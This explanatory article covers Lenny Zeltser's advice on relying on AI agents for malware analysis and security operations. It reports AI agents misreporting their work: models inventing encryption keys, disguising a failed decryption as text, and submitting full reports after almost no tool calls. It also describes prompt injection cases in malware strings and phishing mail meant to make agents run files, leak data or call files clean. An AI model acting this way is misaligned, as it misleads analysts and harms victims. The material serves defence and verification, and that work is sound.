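# Lenny Zeltser on the risks of relying on language models in security operations

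## Who Lenny Zeltser is and how AI agents are used in security work

Lenny Zeltser is a cybersecurity executive, a teacher at the SANS Institute (a training organisation for security professionals) and the creator of REMnux, a free Linux toolkit for analysing malicious software, or malware. In 2026 he published a series of tools and guides for using language models in security work. A language model, or LLM, is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and responds to requests by producing text, including code and analysis. Zeltser's warnings about relying on these models appear mostly in those guides, as advice to people who have already decided to use the models.

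### From malware courses to AI tools

Zeltser started in IT as a Unix system administrator, moved to Windows systems and then wrote software for a while, according to the SANS Institute profile *Lenny Zeltser*. In *Security Leadership with a Business Mindset*, Zeltser says he has more than 25 years of experience in the field. He studied computer science at the University of Pennsylvania and earned an MBA at MIT Sloan. He led security consulting at a firm that is now part of Lumen, developed a managed security service at NCR, and ran product management at an endpoint security startup that Rapid7 later bought. Dark Reading's *Lenny Zeltser* identifies the startup as Minerva Labs. At Axonius, which sells software for keeping track of a company's technology, he began as vice-president of product, then created and filled the role of chief information security officer, responsible for the company's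 own security.

Zeltser's description of the security job reflects his years working on products. He wants to find ways to say "yes" to business initiatives while managing the risk. He does not argue against using AI in security, and wants to adopt it and other new technology "practically and responsibly".

Zeltser's AI tools grew out of his teaching. An older SANS Institute profile lists him as the primary author of FOR610, the institute's course on reverse-engineering malware, and as the author of SEC402, a course on cybersecurity writing. In *REMnux v8*, Zeltser recalls that he released the first REMnux toolkit in 2010 to package the utilities he needed for teaching malware analysis. After fifteen years and eight major releases, it holds over 200 tools, and the latest version connects them to AI agents. His writing course contributed to a second tool, which gives AI assistants his guidance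 on incident reports.

### Where a model enters the work

A security operations team watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack and responds when it finds them. Monitoring software raises many more alerts than there are attacks, so analysts triage them by gathering context from logs and deciding which ones to investigate. A language model can condense that context into a paragraph. Redmond Magazine's *Using LLMs in SecOps Without Handing AI the Keys* (2026) reports that models already summarise alerts from Microsoft's Defender security products and draft updates during incidents.

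When an alert leads to a suspicious file, the analyst wants to know what the file does, whether it contacts a server that the attacker controls, and how it stays on the machine. The analyst also collects indicators of compromise, which are traces that suggest a system has been attacked, such as a domain name or a file's fingerprint. The team can then search for these elsewhere. Zeltser's *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux* describes an AI system that plans an approach, picks and runs the tools, interprets their output and tries another technique when the first one fails. If no existing tool can decode an artefact, the system writes a script to do it.

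Once the team believes an intrusion is real, it has to contain it. That may mean cutting a machine off the network, disabling an account or removing a phishing message from every mailbox it reached. Software with the right permissions is attractive because it can do these things as soon as a detection fires. But a mistaken action takes effect immediately, whereas someone reading a poor summary still has a chance to catch the error before anything happens. Zeltser points out in *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (August 2026) that one wrong deletion in a phishing clean-up can permanently remove a legitimate message.

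The last task is writing the report. Zeltser notes in *Write Good Incident Response Reports Using Your AI Tool* that executives, boards, regulators and legal teams read it to learn what happened, why it matters and what the organisation is doing about it. A model can draft the report from an analyst's raw notes or criticise an existing draft. Errors in the report reach people outside the team who can't check them against the logs.

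In the 2026 SANS AI Survey, which Zeltser cites in the August article, 41% of organisations reported using generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, and 39% said they used it informally, with no policy. If those answers are representative, about half of the organisations using generative AI for security tasks have no policy on what it may do.

### Agents, errors and hostile text

A language model on its own only produces text. If an analyst gives it notes on a ransomware attack, it returns a draft report, which a person then reads, corrects or throws away. An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. If asked what a suspicious program does, an agent might run one tool to list the readable text inside the file, find signs of compression, and then run a second tool to unpack it, without needing a person to choose that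 second step.

The agent usually gets its tools through an *MCP server*, a program that provides tools or guidance to AI agents using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Zeltser has built a REMnux server that lets an agent run the toolkit's programs, and a report-writing server that returns guidelines when a user asks for help with, say, an executive summary. The report-writing server runs no analysis, and the user's own AI tool applies the guidelines.

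Two of the risks concern error. A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact, often in confident wording. For example, a model might report that a program contacts a particular domain when that domain appears nowhere in the file or its network traffic. *Overtrust* is accepting a model's output with less checking than its error rate warrants. An analyst who blocks that domain across the whole company because the report reads well has overtrusted the model. Better models may not fix this, because as errors become rarer, people get less practice at catching them and may stop looking.

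Zeltser uses neither word in *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, the cheat sheet he published in September 2026, but he describes the same problem when he tells analysts to expect some of an agent's conclusions to be wrong "even if they sound right". Ollila (2026) starts from the same problem of plausible but incorrect output, along with the handling of sensitive data, in *Secure Use of Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Decision Support*, a master's thesis on models as assistants to security analysts.

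The remaining risk is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides text in material that a model reads to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. Security teams are unusually exposed to it because a large part of their job is reading material that attackers wrote. Zeltser gives the example of a malware sample containing a request, addressed to the agent, to fetch a file and run it. Heather Wilde Renze, a technology executive, told Redmond Magazine why prompt injection is more dangerous with agents: "An injected instruction doesn't just return bad output, it does something."

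Zeltser has some evidence that other practitioners worry about this too. He and Sounil Yu, his collaborator on a catalogue of products that secure AI systems, surveyed more than 300 security professionals about how their organisations protect AI. In September 2026 Zeltser reported that respondents' most common worries were the data flowing through an AI system while it runs (prompts, retrieved content, memory) and the credentials that agents act with. Those two assets, along with the software that connects models to tools, were also the least likely to have a dedicated security control. The respondents volunteered after a public invitation, so the sample probably leans towards people who already take the subject seriously.

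### What he claims for AI, and what he does not

Zeltser promotes AI for this work. In his article on REMnux, he argues that agents can plan an investigation and reason about what they find, but that a generic model lacks practitioners' knowledge and access to the tools. If it is given both, he expects AI to speed up experienced researchers' work and let beginners use techniques they might not otherwise have. Analysts still direct the case by framing the questions, validating the findings and deciding what to pursue next. Zeltser writes that AI "doesn't replace their judgment" and that analysts should treat its conclusions as "hypotheses to verify".

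Zeltser's caution is easier to accept than his promise of speed, which he supports with demonstrations but no measurements. The REMnux article includes a replay of an agent working through four samples, among them an IoT botnet program and a disguised password-stealing trojan. The replay can show that an agent is able to finish a case, but not how often an agent gets one wrong or how long a person then spends checking. The report-writing article similarly relies on simulated interactions. Zeltser also makes the servers he recommends. They are free, and he may well be right about the problem they address, but he already had a solution to offer when he described it.

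Entry-level analysts gain the most when an AI agent carries out techniques they could not have carried out alone, but they are also the least able to tell whether it did so properly. Zeltser answers that they have to learn the craft anyway. SANS advertises his session on the subject by saying that AI can speed malware analysis "but only with expert guidance".

He applies similar rules to his own use of AI outside malware analysis. In July 2026 Zeltser introduced *Cyber Company Profiles*, a free site on which AI gathers public information about hundreds of security companies and scores them. He built it partly because generic assistants gave him a different answer each time he asked about a vendor, and any of those answers could be incomplete or wrong. On his site, the AI answers a fixed set of questions using fixed scales, and the site shows its reasons and sources. This makes the profiles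 easier to compare but doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. Zeltser concedes that the AI can misunderstand a source or miss context that a human expert would catch, and he asks readers to treat each profile as one perspective and do their own checking.

Zeltser does not think a person must approve every action indefinitely. The Security Autonomy Matrix lets an agent's authority widen as its record improves and shrink when it makes mistakes. He thinks people add the most before the AI starts, by setting direction, and after it finishes, by judging the result.

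Readers can learn about REMnux v8's AI support without seeing Zeltser's caution about it. His release announcement presents that support as the most notable change but does not mention verifying an agent's conclusions; that advice is in the companion article. It's FOSS's independent report, *Reverse Engineering Linux Distro REMnux Marks 15 Years With Major v8 Release*, describes the AI as planning the analysis, selecting the tools, understanding the output and correlating the results, but omits the point about hypotheses.

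### The works and their dates

Five works carry most of the warnings:

- **By early 2026:** the incident-report writing server, which gives an AI tool Zeltser's guidance on drafting and reviewing reports.
- **Early 2026:** REMnux v8 and its MCP server, which let an agent run the malware analysis tools.
- **24 August 2026:** *The Security Autonomy Matrix: Deciding AI Authority*, a table for recording what each security agent may do and how independently.
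- **24 September 2026:** *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, a one-page cheat sheet on directing an agent and verifying its findings.
- **3 November 2026:** *Designing a Malware Analysis Lab With REMnux*, a guide to where the agent should run and what it may reach.

The first date is the latest the writing server could have launched. Zeltser's *Articles on REMnux* lists posts from newest to oldest, and the report-writing article appears below the one on the REMnux MCP server, which appears below the v8 announcement. So the writing server came first of the three, possibly before the turn of the year. *IR Writing Guidelines for AI Assistants* (Zeltser, 2026), the guidance file behind the server, is dated 26 May 2026, but that is the date of version 1.5.1, a later revision.

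No statement by Zeltser on language models has been found with a firm date in 2023, 2024 or 2025, though an interview or passing remark from those years may well exist. The closest match is his earlier talk at RSAC, a security industry conference, titled *How to Keep Your Cool and Write Powerful Incident Response Reports*. He gave advice on structure, clarity and summaries that decision-makers will read, and the talk's description has nothing about AI. He later built its insights into the writing server. His advice on reports therefore predates its use with AI, but it is unknown whether he doubted AI's conclusions before he built his tools.

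## Wrong conclusions in malware analysis and how an analyst checks them

In Zeltser's setup for AI-assisted malware analysis, a human analyst directs the case and an AI agent carries out the analysis using the REMnux toolkit. The REMnux MCP server passes the agent's commands to the tools and provides guidance on which ones suit a given file and how to interpret the results. The tools run on REMnux, in a virtual machine or container that the analyst can delete if a sample does something unexpected.

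Zeltser's cheat sheet describes two ways for an analyst and an AI agent to share the work. In an agent-led investigation, the agent plans, runs the tools and interprets the output by itself. In an analyst-led investigation, the analyst plans, and both run tools and interpret the output. Either way, the analyst alone verifies the findings and is responsible for the conclusions. Zeltser expects more mistakes when the agent leads, and he suggests capping its running time so that it can't retry a failing approach for hours.

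### What a generic model lacks

In the abstract of his September talk at Blue Team Con, a security conference in Chicago, Zeltser (2026) writes that generic models produce "shallow, unreliable results". A model without access to tools can only comment on malware, and one that can run the tools but lacks practitioners' knowledge can still misread their output.

One of Zeltser's examples is GetProcAddress, a Windows function that a program calls to find the address of another function. Capa, a tool that lists what a program seems able to do, flags its use. But nearly every Windows program uses GetProcAddress, so a model that took the flag as a sign of malice would label almost any Windows program malicious. The REMnux server adds a note to the results pointing this out and prompts the agent to consider harmless explanations first. He thinks this matters most when an agent chains dozens of tool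 calls and nobody reviews each step.

Another example is the exit code, the number a command-line program returns when it finishes. Zero normally means success and anything else means an error. But several malware analysis tools return a non-zero code when they find something, such as a match for a YARA rule (a pattern that analysts write to recognise malware). An ordinary connection to the command line would record these successful runs as failures. Zeltser's server interprets each code according to the tool that returned it.

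The server also shortens tool output once the total passes about 32 kilobytes, and saves the full text to a file. This keeps the output from filling the agent's context window, but the agent may then be reasoning from a summary. To check the reasoning, an analyst should open the saved file.

All of this is plausible, but neither the talk's abstract nor Zeltser's published walkthroughs compare the same agent with and without the server, so they don't show how many errors the server prevents.

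### Errors the cheat sheet warns about

Some errors start with the analyst's prompt. An analyst who asks why a file is malicious has already suggested the answer, and the agent may adopt it. Zeltser recommends describing the sample neutrally and asking bounded questions, such as what a particular function does. Analysts who already have a theory should ask the agent for alternatives and for a way to test each one.

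An agent may also reuse conclusions from earlier reports, so Zeltser advises hiding those reports from it. G DATA's *LLMs in Security Research* (2026) describes a case that shows the risk, though no agent was involved. The German antivirus company received a suspicious file and a link to a published analysis of the malware it supposedly contained. The file was clean. The article gave no file hash (a fingerprint that identifies an exact file), so G DATA couldn't tell whether the article was wrong or described a different file. An agent that had read the article might well have called the harmless file malicious. When an agent uses outside intelligence, Zeltser wants the analyst to check which findings came from the sample itself.

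Other errors come from misreading tool output. Zeltser tells analysts to check that each indicator came from the sample and not from a tool's own banner or help text. G DATA's *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026) records this mistake. One of the company's analysts gave GPT 5.1-mini an Office document that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's equation editor. The model called the document clean because it contained no macros, but flagged the domain decalage.info as very suspicious. The domain is the analysis tool's own website, and the tool prints the address in its header. The larger GPT 5.1 later made the same mistake.

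A tool that crashes or times out finds nothing, and an agent can report this as a clean result. The analyst checks the log to see whether the tool finished. Zeltser also has analysts confirm that the agent covered every item they assigned before accepting that it is done.

A packed program stores its code in compressed or encrypted form and unpacks it when it runs. Malware authors pack programs to hide what they do, but ordinary software companies pack theirs too, and both use techniques that make debugging harder. Zeltser says the analyst should challenge the agent if it calls either feature malicious. When a claim turns out to be wrong, the agent should drop it and recheck every conclusion that relied on it.

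### Deciding whether to block a domain

Suppose an agent reports that a sample contacts a certain domain, and the analyst has to decide whether to block it across the company. The analyst can use the cheat sheet to check whether the evidence is a string in the sample, code that could contact the domain, or an observation of the sample contacting it.

To check an agent's claim that a domain belongs to an attacker, the analyst first asks the agent for the tool output behind the claim and looks for it in the log. If the domain isn't there, the agent hallucinated it. If the domain appears only in a tool's header, it didn't come from the sample. The analyst drops the claim in either case. If the domain is a string inside the sample, it might be the attacker's server, a link in a licence notice or the address of a software library. That isn't enough evidence to block the domain, but it justifies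 searching the company's network logs for machines that have looked it up, since the search disrupts nobody.

Next the analyst reads the code that uses the string and finds that it passes the domain to a routine that opens a connection. This shows that the program can contact the domain, although that code may never run. The agent may also have misunderstood how the program builds the address. *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI* (Apvrille and Nakov, 2025) describes such a case in Goldoon, a botnet program. The AI gave a web address ending in the name of the device's processor type. The guess was sensible, but Goldoon encrypts the name before adding it to the address. Anyone searching the logs for the AI's version would have missed the real traffic.

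Finally, the analyst runs the sample in an isolated lab, where REMnux can answer its requests, and sees it look up the domain and try to connect. This confirms the agent's claim but doesn't quite settle whether to block the domain. Malware can communicate through legitimate services that employees also use, and it can contact decoys. In *Beating XLoader at Speed* (2025), Check Point's Alexey Bukhteyev explains that observing XLoader, an information-stealing program, can mislead analysts because it hides its real servers among dozens of fake ones and may not show its malicious behaviour at all if it detects a test environment.

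Blocking the domain is reasonable if the sample contacts it and nobody has a legitimate use for it. If the only evidence is the code, a temporary block may be worth the risk when it would disrupt little and is easy to lift. A string alone justifies searching and watching for the domain. Zeltser doesn't set these thresholds. In his sheet, he asks what the analyst should verify before acting and leaves the answer to the analyst.

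### Zeltser's two published sessions

In *Analyzing a Trojanized Chrome Installer*, Zeltser follows an agent through 27 tool calls over two sessions totalling about ten minutes. The sample was a 26-megabyte file named cherome.exe, presented as Chrome's installer. Automated tools labelled it as both AutoIt (a scripting language) and UPX (a common packer). The agent tried to extract an AutoIt script and to decompress the file with UPX. Both attempts failed, which showed that the labels were wrong. The sample used Gentee, a less familiar installer framework.

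When no existing tool could open the archive, the agent looked up the format's documentation and wrote a parser that recovered the names, sizes and checksums of the three files inside: a Chrome installer, a Cloudflare tunnel installer and an encoded script. It also emulated the program, imitating Windows closely enough to trace 62 system calls, but the emulation halted before the second stage.

Zeltser concludes that the Chrome installer is a decoy, the tunnel connects to the attacker and the script runs the attack. He may be right, but the walkthrough never shows the agent extracting or running any of the three files, and he writes that their names "tell the entire story". By the standard of the cheat sheet he published later, a file name is only a string, and the sample's own name was already misleading. His Blue Team Con abstract says the system completed "full investigations" in about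 ten minutes with 25 to 30 tool calls, but "full" is a generous description if this session was one of them.

In the other session, *Analyzing an Obfuscated AutoIt Info-Stealer*, the agent worked largely alone and made more than 30 calls in about eight minutes. It decoded a script that disguised its commands with over 50 variable substitutions, determined that the script assembled a program from fragments, and wrote Python code to do the same. The code produced a valid 1.1-megabyte Windows program. This finding is strong because another analyst can repeat the assembly and compare the files.

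The claims about what the program does are weaker. Zeltser's table lists keylogging, screenshot capture, credit card parsing and six other capabilities, each supported by a YARA match or a capa detection. The walkthrough doesn't show the program recording any keystrokes. A compiled AutoIt program contains the language's general-purpose interpreter as well as the attacker's code, and some of the rules may have matched the interpreter instead.

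Zeltser ends both walkthroughs with a note that behavioural labels from YARA and capa are "indicative rather than definitive", and in the second he applies this to malware family names as well. But the keylogging, screenshots and card parsing appear as plain facts in the verdict at the top of the second walkthrough, and a hurried reader may not read past it.

### How accurate outside researchers found the AI

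Apvrille and Nakov compared AI-assisted analyses of three Linux malware samples with reports by other researchers. They used models available in early 2025, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and judged the assisted work equal or better overall. For one program, the assisted analysis explained command-line arguments that the human report hadn't mentioned. Across the wider set of samples they studied, the AI invented two botnet commands where the malware had a single file-transfer command, described code that only printed a network card's address as "manipulation", and often left things out. Apvrille and Nakov did the assisted analyses and the scoring themselves, so their quality ratings are informed opinions.

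Bukhteyev reports faster work on harder malware. Using GPT-5, he produced a working script for XLoader's hidden system calls in 55 minutes, decrypted its strings in 20 and recovered a first batch of domains in 48. He says this task used to take days. The model sometimes invented encryption keys, and when one decryption produced garbage, it applied a further encoding to make the result look like text. Bukhteyev then required it to quote the uploaded data, with the exact location, for every number and algorithm. He still had to point the model to where XLoader set two of the keys.

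In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result for language models. They ran nine models five times each on two small programs that 48 people had already analysed, and scored every written explanation out of seven. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 on the first program and 6.0 on the second, compared with 6.7 and 5.5 for the ten best humans. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did about as well. These three models took around 11 minutes per program, while the best humans averaged 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other.

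This result counts against part of Zeltser's explanation. Doria and colleagues gave the models a professional reverse-engineering program but no analysis strategy, and the best ones still matched skilled humans, so tool access seems to have been enough for them on these tasks. However, the programs were puzzles, not malware, and the models only read code. The test included no misleading YARA matches and didn't require the models to decide whether a program was malicious. In G DATA's test on real malware, descriptions of when and how to use each tool made a large difference to speed and quality.

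The weaker models failed in a way that Zeltser's checks should catch. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the agent made at most two useful tool calls but still submitted a full report. An analyst who asked for the tool output behind each finding would spot such a report immediately.

Zeltser got inconsistent answers from generic assistants about security vendors. In reverse engineering, consistency depends on the model. GPT-5.5 Pro got the same score in all five runs on the second program, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the first had a standard deviation as large as their average. Bukhteyev's model identified different functions in two sessions as the one that decoded XLoader's system calls. Both functions did, so each answer was incomplete. Part of the code was still encrypted in the first session, which may explain the difference.

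Benchmark scores need careful interpretation. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles and found that models could answer some public puzzles from the descriptions alone. After superficial changes to the puzzles, the models still solved most of those they had solved before, so they were also doing real analysis. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) uses logs from real malware but asks multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't test whether a model would invent a domain name.

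### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Going by the available figures, an agent still seems to save some time even when an analyst must verify everything it produces. G DATA's analyst had once spent about six hours working out how to decrypt a difficult sample and writing a script to do it. GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each produced a working script in 30 minutes, and the analyst thought the time saved would be drastic even with an hour of checking and improvement. Apvrille and Nakov estimated savings of between half a day and three days per sample, after counting the time spent on the AI's errors. They warn that their estimates could be off by a day, so the AI might not have saved any time on Goldoon, where they estimated a saving of half a day.

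The effort needed to check an agent's work depends heavily on what it produces. An analyst can test a decryption script by making sure it doesn't just print an invented answer, then running it on the sample. Written reports can't be tested this way, and those G DATA's analyst had the AI recheck in five verification passes still contained frequent mistakes in indicators, file relationships and the places where malware installs itself. The analyst trusted the verdicts least. Newer models are probably better, and G DATA acknowledges substantial progress in a later article but gives no new error rate.

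Zeltser wants analysts to confirm each important claim by another method, such as running the sample after reading its code, rather than verify everything equally. This keeps the work manageable, but it catches false statements better than omissions. When G DATA's analyst asked Sonnet for the address of a malware sample's next stage, the model searched the extracted files and found nothing, because the sample built the address while running. The analyst knew to suggest emulation because they had already solved the sample by hand.

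A novice might have accepted the empty result. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) measures how much AI helps novices and experts. In the study, 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed the two programs used in the later comparison, one with AI help and one without. AI help raised the novices' rate of comprehension by about 98%, to roughly the experts' level, while the experts gained little. Hallucinations harmed some of the experts' work, particularly when they were looking for vulnerabilities. Basque and colleagues conclude that interpreting the AI's results still takes expertise.

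Zeltser wants analysts to learn assembly language, among other skills, and tells them to run the core tools themselves before delegating broader work. Learning this takes time, but a beginner with an agent can produce convincing reports right away. Until beginners have these skills, they are safest delegating work that they can test. G DATA's analyst, who has 11 years' experience, once spent half an hour reaching the second stage of a sample, and then a relative novice posted an AI-written script that unpacked every stage. The novice could check that script by running it. A beginner can't check a verdict on whether a file is malicious that way and would need an experienced colleague to review it, a step Zeltser doesn't mention in his cheat sheet.

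## Confidential data sent to AI providers and hostile text in the evidence

Even an agent that reaches correct findings may have sent a victim's data to an outside company in the process. Most setups use a model that runs on an AI provider's computers because, as Zeltser writes in his November lab guide, "few of us host a capable model locally".

In his article on REMnux, Zeltser explains that when an analyst investigates malware with an AI agent, the sample stays on the REMnux machine, but the prompts, extracted strings, indicators of compromise and analysis summaries go to the AI provider. When the analyst asks what a suspicious program does, the agent sends the question to the provider, and the model replies with a tool to run. REMnux runs the tool on the sample and returns the output to the agent, which sends it to the provider so that the model can choose the next step. A full investigation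 may repeat this dozens of times.

The AI provider can receive confidential data even if the sample itself is never sent. If the agent decompiles the program, turning its machine code back into readable code, the provider receives that code as text. The program's strings can be more sensitive, since malware built for one target might contain the name of an internal server or an employee's stolen password, and a ransom note might name the company. The REMnux server shortens very long output, so less text leaves the machine, but it doesn't filter out confidential data. It keeps the key findings and indicators, which may well be the parts that identify the victim.

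The agent could also upload the sample somewhere else, such as an online scanning service. Zeltser's cheat sheet has the agent ask for approval before uploading any file.

### Choosing who receives the data

Zeltser advises analysts to choose a provider whose data handling policies they trust. In his cheat sheet, he recommends a provider or local model that meets the expectations of the analyst's organisation or clients. That wording is more useful to a consultant, who may trust a provider that the client has never approved. He doesn't explain in either text what makes a policy good. An analyst would want to know at least whether the provider trains models on customers' data, how long it keeps the data and who can read it.

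REMnux's guide *Use Artificial Intelligence* tells analysts not to use default or free models for real work if those models might train on their data. This mistake is easy to make because the toolkit includes OpenCode, an AI assistant with a default model that lets people start experimenting immediately. The guide warns that this model may be free and may use whatever the analyst supplies for training, and suggests switching to another one. Zeltser's article explains how to start OpenCode and then advises readers to pick a provider they trust, but it doesn't mention the default model. An analyst in a hurry could run a client's sample through the default model without seeing the warning. Asking users to choose a model when they first launch OpenCode would probably reach more people than the guide does.

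Analysts who can't send data to an outside provider can run a model on their own hardware. REMnux supports this for the AI plugins in radare2, a reverse-engineering program, and includes an AI-assisted debugger with an offline mode. With a local model, no provider receives the data, and the lab doesn't need an internet connection for the AI.

### Incident notes and the report-writing server

Incident notes can be more sensitive than malware. They may name the employee whose account the attacker took over, the customers whose records the attacker copied and an unfixed weakness. Zeltser's report-writing server helps an AI tool turn such notes into a draft. He tells users that their data "stays local" because the tool doesn't share it with his server. In the privacy statement in the server's guidance file, he promises that the server never requests the notes and instructs the AI to keep them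 local.

Here "local" means only that the notes don't go to Zeltser. When a responder pastes them into ChatGPT, one of the tools Zeltser names, ChatGPT's provider receives them before ChatGPT contacts his server. ChatGPT then requests guidance from the server, for example on ransomware reports, and applies it to the notes on the provider's computers. The server's design therefore can't keep the notes from the provider.

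The design is still good, since a server that collected the notes would give another party a copy. But someone who reads only that the data stays local could wrongly believe that the notes never leave the organization.

Zeltser assumes, in a bracketed remark, that readers are using AI in line with their organisation's policies, and he leaves all questions about the provider to those policies. That works where a policy names the approved tools, but it gives no protection at organisations like the 39% in the SANS survey that had no policy.

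If a report mentions a network address, domain or file fingerprint, Zeltser's guidance file also suggests looking it up through a reputation service such as VirusTotal, provided the user has connected one. The lookup needs only that indicator, but it gives the service a small amount of information about the case.

Users who want to involve fewer companies can download Zeltser's guidance as a file and give it to a local model. The notes then stay on their own hardware, but they have to download any updates to the guidance manually.

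### Instructions hidden in the evidence

Prompt injection can reach an agent through ordinary tool output. For example, a tool that lists the readable text in a program will include any message the attacker left for the agent. The model receives both the analyst's request and the attacker's message as text, and it can't reliably tell which one to obey. *From Data Theft Security Control Doubts*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes a survey that describes this as the inability "to distinguish between instructions and data".

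Email agents are exposed in the same way. One example in Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix is an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. It may be able to read every mailbox in the company, and attackers wrote the messages it is looking for. Zeltser warns that hidden instructions can make an agent use its authorised queries to read data its task never required. If the agent can also send messages or contact outside servers, the attacker could receive that data. He recommends letting the agent read only what its task needs and lowering its autonomy when it handles untrusted content.

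An attacker might only want the agent to give a wrong answer. Text inside a sample could claim that the file is a harmless test program from a well-known company. An agent that believed this would report the file as clean without breaking any rule or contacting a forbidden server. Network restrictions can't prevent this, so the analyst has to catch it with the same checks used for ordinary mistakes.

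The REMnux MCP server has some safeguards against prompt injection, but Zeltser calls isolation of the container or virtual machine "the primary security boundary". REMnux's guide also lists the analyst's judgement as a main defence. It says there is "a small chance" that malicious tool output will influence an agent when the MCP server runs on the analyst's workstation. The guide doesn't quantify that chance, and attackers who know that analysts use agents have a reason to increase it.

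### Zeltser's lab design

A malware lab has to provide a simulated internet for the sample, because many samples stall or exit when they get no network response. But it also has to give the agent a real connection to its model, unless the model is local.

To run the sample, Zeltser sets up two virtual machines on a private network with no internet access. The sample runs on the Windows machine, which sends all its traffic to the other, REMnux, where simulated services can answer in place of the real ones. The analyst saves a clean copy of each machine beforehand and can restore it if something goes wrong.

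REMnux gets one outside connection for the agent, restricted to a short list of permitted destinations. The list can consist of just the AI model's address. Analysts may add threat intelligence sources, but Zeltser points out that a manipulated agent could send data to, or fetch files from, any destination on the list. The restriction also keeps the agent from installing new tools without approval. He suggests adding a firewall on the computer that hosts the lab, because limits set inside the agent's own machine are weaker than limits enforced outside it.

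This design makes it harder for an attacker to receive stolen data, but the AI provider still receives the same strings and summaries. The connection that carries them is the only one that must stay open, unless the analyst uses a local model.

Zeltser recommends running the agent on REMnux, where a hijacked agent would be acting on a disposable machine. But REMnux then needs an outside connection. If the analyst also runs a sample on REMnux, as they might with Linux malware, the sample shares the machine with that connection and the agent's credentials.

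If the agent runs on the analyst's workstation instead, REMnux can stay offline. The agent can also use the analyst's files and notes, which is convenient but gives a hijacked agent much more to steal or damage. Zeltser calls this the higher-risk option and recommends a sandbox that restricts which files the agent can read and which servers it can contact. The sandbox is useful even without an attacker, because an agent that opens notes from another client's case while looking for background may send them to the provider.

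Some investigations need real internet access, for example to see what a suspicious website does. Zeltser allows the Windows machine a temporary connection. While it is open, the malware sample can contact its real servers, attack other systems or try to reach the local network. The attackers may also see the lab's IP address, which they could use to follow the investigation or to show the analyst different content. He suggests using a VPN, which hides the lab's address but doesn't make the sample less dangerous.

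### What security teams reported

Respondents to the AI Security Decisions survey by Zeltser and Yu worried most about the data flowing through agents and the credentials agents use. Yet both were among the assets least likely to have a dedicated control, meaning one the organisation set up specifically for that asset. In *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) calls the data "runtime AI data" and ranks the assets without giving percentages, so the size of the gap isn't clear.

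In July 2026, Zeltser and Yu's catalogue listed 239 products for securing AI, almost half of which offered protection for runtime data, so a lack of products doesn't explain the gap. Yet respondents mostly relied on general security tools they already had, and used AI-specific products least. Some may have decided their existing tools were good enough. A new product can also add to the exposure, because software that filters prompts has to read them. Zeltser tells buyers to ask vendors which prompts and other data leave the organisation.

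Runtime data is a broad category, which makes the answers harder to interpret. *AI Defense Matrix* (Zeltser and Yu, 2026), the framework behind the survey, places defences against prompt injection and data leaks in the same cell. A respondent who worried about runtime data could have been thinking of a provider keeping confidential prompts, an attacker hiding instructions in a document, or both. When Zeltser invited SANS Institute readers to take part, he said that he and Yu were unsure they had grouped the assets correctly.

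According to SANS Institute's *The AI Security Decisions No One Has Benchmarked Yet* (2026), anyone whose job included securing AI could take the survey, whatever their title. The press release promised anonymity and gave a public link to the ten questions, which took about five minutes. Several respondents could have worked for the same company, so the rankings can't show how common these gaps are across all organisations.

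It's also often unclear who decides which AI providers analysts may use. Fewer than half of the respondents in Zeltser's survey said that the chief information security officer or central security leadership was primarily accountable for decisions about securing AI. One in eight said accountability was shared, with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't decided who was accountable. This last group was small, but its members were about twice as likely as respondents whose security chief was accountable to report no dedicated control for any AI asset.

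Managers and staff may also disagree about how prepared they are. In the survey that ASIS describes, 65% of executives said their organisation had tools or processes for responding to data leaks and prompt injection caused by the misuse of tools. Only 35% of staff agreed. The staff may not know about some of these processes, which would then be of little help to them during an incident.

### A stronger remote model or a private local one

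In the Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, 61% of security leaders named the exposure of sensitive data among their greatest concerns about AI use. But documented cases from 2025 or 2026 of a security team's evidence leaking through an AI provider are harder to find, and Zeltser's guides cite none. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company might never find out that its server names ended up in a model's training data.

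A local model avoids that risk but may make more mistakes. Doria and colleagues found a wide gap between the best and weakest models they compared. A local model needn't be one of the weak ones, but the team has to own hardware that can run it. Accuracy matters to victims as well as privacy, because if a local model misses the domain that the malware contacts, the attacker may keep access to the victim's network for longer.

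For common malware with no victim's data in it, the stronger remote model seems the better choice, since the provider learns little that isn't already public. For a sample from a client's network, the client should approve the provider first. If the client refuses, the analyst must use a local model or do the work by hand.

The bounded questions and decoding scripts that Zeltser recommends can limit disclosure as well as make checking easier. An analyst could give a remote model a single decoding function that contains nothing about the victim, ask for a script, and run the script separately so that the decoded text stays on the machine. If the agent runs the script itself, the decoded text goes to the provider with the rest of the tool output.

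Incident reports are harder to divide up because the model can't write one without the facts of the case. Responders can replace the names of people, customers and systems with placeholders before pasting in their notes, then restore them in the finished draft. The provider would still receive an account of how the attack worked, and a well-publicised incident might be recognisable from that alone.

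## Deciding which actions a security agent may take without approval

Checking an AI agent's findings offers little protection if the agent can disconnect a computer or delete an email by itself, so someone has to decide beforehand which actions need a person's approval. Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix records those decisions, with one row for each security workflow in which an agent's mistakes would be serious or hard to reverse.

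Zeltser says leaders have little established guidance for this decision, and cites the SANS survey, in which 41% of organisations had a strict policy on generative AI for security tasks and 39% used it informally without one. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) confirms both figures, from 536 security and IT professionals, and adds that another 13% want to use generative AI for security tasks but don't yet. The question covers any security use, and the most common uses were analysing logs, explaining threats and writing code, so the 39% aren't necessarily letting agents act without rules. Only 7% of those using AI described their deployment as fully autonomous.

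### Five levels and five kinds of action

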